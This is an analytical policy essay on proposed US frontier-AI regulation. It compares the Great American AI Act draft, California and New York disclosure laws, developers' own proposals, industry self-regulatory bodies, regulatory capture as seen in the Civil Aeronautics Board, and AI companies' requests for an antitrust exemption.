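The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cover companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as likely to be covered. These companies would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman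 Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Those that failed to comply could face civil penalties and court orders. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft gives no federal agency a veto over releases. The revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale yet, which a spending test would catch.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* suggests covering whoever provides a model to the public, because companies like OpenAI both develop and deploy models. This rule is simpler, but it could also cover a pharmacy whose app answers questions with someone else's model. The pharmacy would struggle to write a plan for preventing catastrophic risks in a model it had not trained.

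### Disclosure laws in the states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Illinois will soon require independent audits. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to get permission before releasing a model or gives customers a right to buy one.

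Utility regulation in some states began in much the same way. Massachusetts created a railroad commission in 1869 that could investigate and publish its findings but had very little power to compel railroads to act. Its leading member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., expected public opinion to pressure them into complying.

Publicity can change AI developers' behavior too. Anthropic agreed to make its hidden limit on Fable 5 visible after researchers complained. But publicity works only if someone notices the problem and has influence over the company. A developer can satisfy a disclosure law with a safety plan that commits it to very little. A state official who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to find another law to block the release.

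### What the developers ask for

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI asks Congress to build on the state laws. The most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. Large developers would also have to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI does not ask for a general exemption from liability, whereas Ball's private certification plan includes a liability shield.

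If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. If the limit were 30 days and a test needed 45, for example, the public would get the model before CAISI got the results. OpenAI recommends proper funding for CAISI, but a later Congress could cut the budget and turn the mandatory test into a waiting period. A fairer rule might let CAISI extend the deadline once if it explained why.

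OpenAI would gain a single set of rules, because the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. The company would also keep the final decision on every release. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognized evaluation, which would favor companies that can complete the process quickly. OpenAI's minimum requirements for a federal framework include nothing on access or price.

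Other companies want different institutions:

- Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The developers would presumably get a large part in writing the standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.
- Anthropic accepts a government power to block releases. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic already applies a version of this limit to itself, so a law would impose the same cost on its competitors.
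- Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Without one, Meta would keep its freedom to release models on its own schedule.

OpenAI is probably correct that one good national standard would be better than 50 different ones, even if the company would benefit from it. The companies' interests are more useful for identifying what their plans leave out than for judging what they propose. A safety regulator would cost them money, but a duty to serve competitors or a limit on prices would reduce their control over their own products.

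### An industry body with a regulator above it

Regulation of the electricity grid is a more developed version of Hassabis's idea. After a blackout across the northeastern United States in 2003, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authority over the grid's reliability. An industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the standards. The commission approves each standard and can request new ones. Christopher Covino, writing for the policy institute CEPA, recommends this arrangement for AI. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could become the industry body.

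The arrangement draws on the industry's expertise, and Covino thinks it could win Republican votes that a traditional regulator would not. He admits that it risks weak standards and self-policing. The risk is probably greater for AI than for electricity. One grid company's mistake can black out its neighbors on the shared network, so each company has a strong reason to insist that the others are careful. But an unsafe AI model harms the public first, and the developer's competitors might gain customers from the scandal.

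Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works under federal securities laws and that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version without such laws or an agency behind it would enforce whatever standards the developers chose. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that backing. An industry body could therefore do much of the technical work for the agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose, but could not replace it.

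### The airline board and capture

The main objection to all these regulators is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938. An airline that wanted to fly a new interstate route had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the service, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. In about 40 years, the board approved no new trunk airlines (the major national carriers). A Senate inquiry under Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974, none of which the board granted.

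Passengers paid for this protection through higher fares. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, outside the board's authority, and charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for trips of similar length. Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978 and later abolished the board.

Thierer's essay makes a similar argument about government ownership of AI, which he expects to replace competition with political decisions. The airline record supports him on one important point, since officials who can refuse entry for economic reasons will face constant pressure from existing companies. But the economic test, rather than the safety test, had kept new airlines out, as they entered in large numbers after 1978 while the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying airlines for safety.

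An AI statute could follow the same division. It could require the regulator to license every applicant that passes published safety tests, and forbid it to consider whether the market needs another developer. Of the current proposals, Jayapal's, which calls for a vote in Congress, is the most exposed to lobbying by competitors, because members could vote no for any reason. OpenAI could lobby against a competitor's charter, and the competitor would have no obvious way to appeal.

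A captured safety regulator is more likely to be too lenient than to keep newcomers out. One cause of leniency is dependence on money from the companies it supervises. Before Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, it paid more than a tenth of the budget of the federal office that supervised it. Charter fees would fund Jayapal's proposed authority, and if fees rose with a company's size, a few companies would supply most of the money. Direct funding from Congress would reduce this dependence, although Congress can also underfund an agency.

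A second enforcer gives some protection if the first becomes too friendly with the companies it regulates. Jayapal would leave state laws in force and give a council of state attorneys general an advisory role. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws on frontier safety, so fewer other enforcers could expose a weak federal regulator. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to be wary of federal preemption, even for people who would prefer a single set of rules.

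Supporters of regulation reply that companies without a regulator write their own rules. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry." This is true of frontier AI, as Klyman's comparison of usage policies showed. The government also intervened without a dedicated agency, as Anthropic learned from the Commerce Department's letter in June. Companies lobby for such informal decisions too, and outsiders are less likely to find out about the lobbying than they would be with an agency that published its reasons.

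### The request for an antitrust exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law, which would let them slow development together. Regulated industries used to receive such exemptions. The companies may not all want the same thing. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

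Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Existing law leaves considerable room for such talks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance could cover most of what OpenAI asks for in its blueprint, which is legal certainty when developers share warnings, test methods and lessons from incidents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises the harder question of whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate new releases for safety need special protection.

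An agreement to delay new models is legally much riskier, so the companies' concern is at least partly genuine. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down because their race was unsafe would be making nearly the same argument.

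Such an agreement could also be very profitable. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all postponed their next models by six months, each could save on training and keep selling its current model without fear of a better one. Customers could not tell how much of the delay served safety.

Regulated industries have had this kind of permission before. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on several busy routes, and its approval protected them from antitrust suits. But the board had to review the agreement, and it controlled the airlines' fares. If AI developers received an exemption without being overseen by a regulator, they would have one of the main privileges of a utility and none of the duties. If a slowdown is necessary, Congress could require the same testing period for every developer, so the companies would not have to negotiate one.
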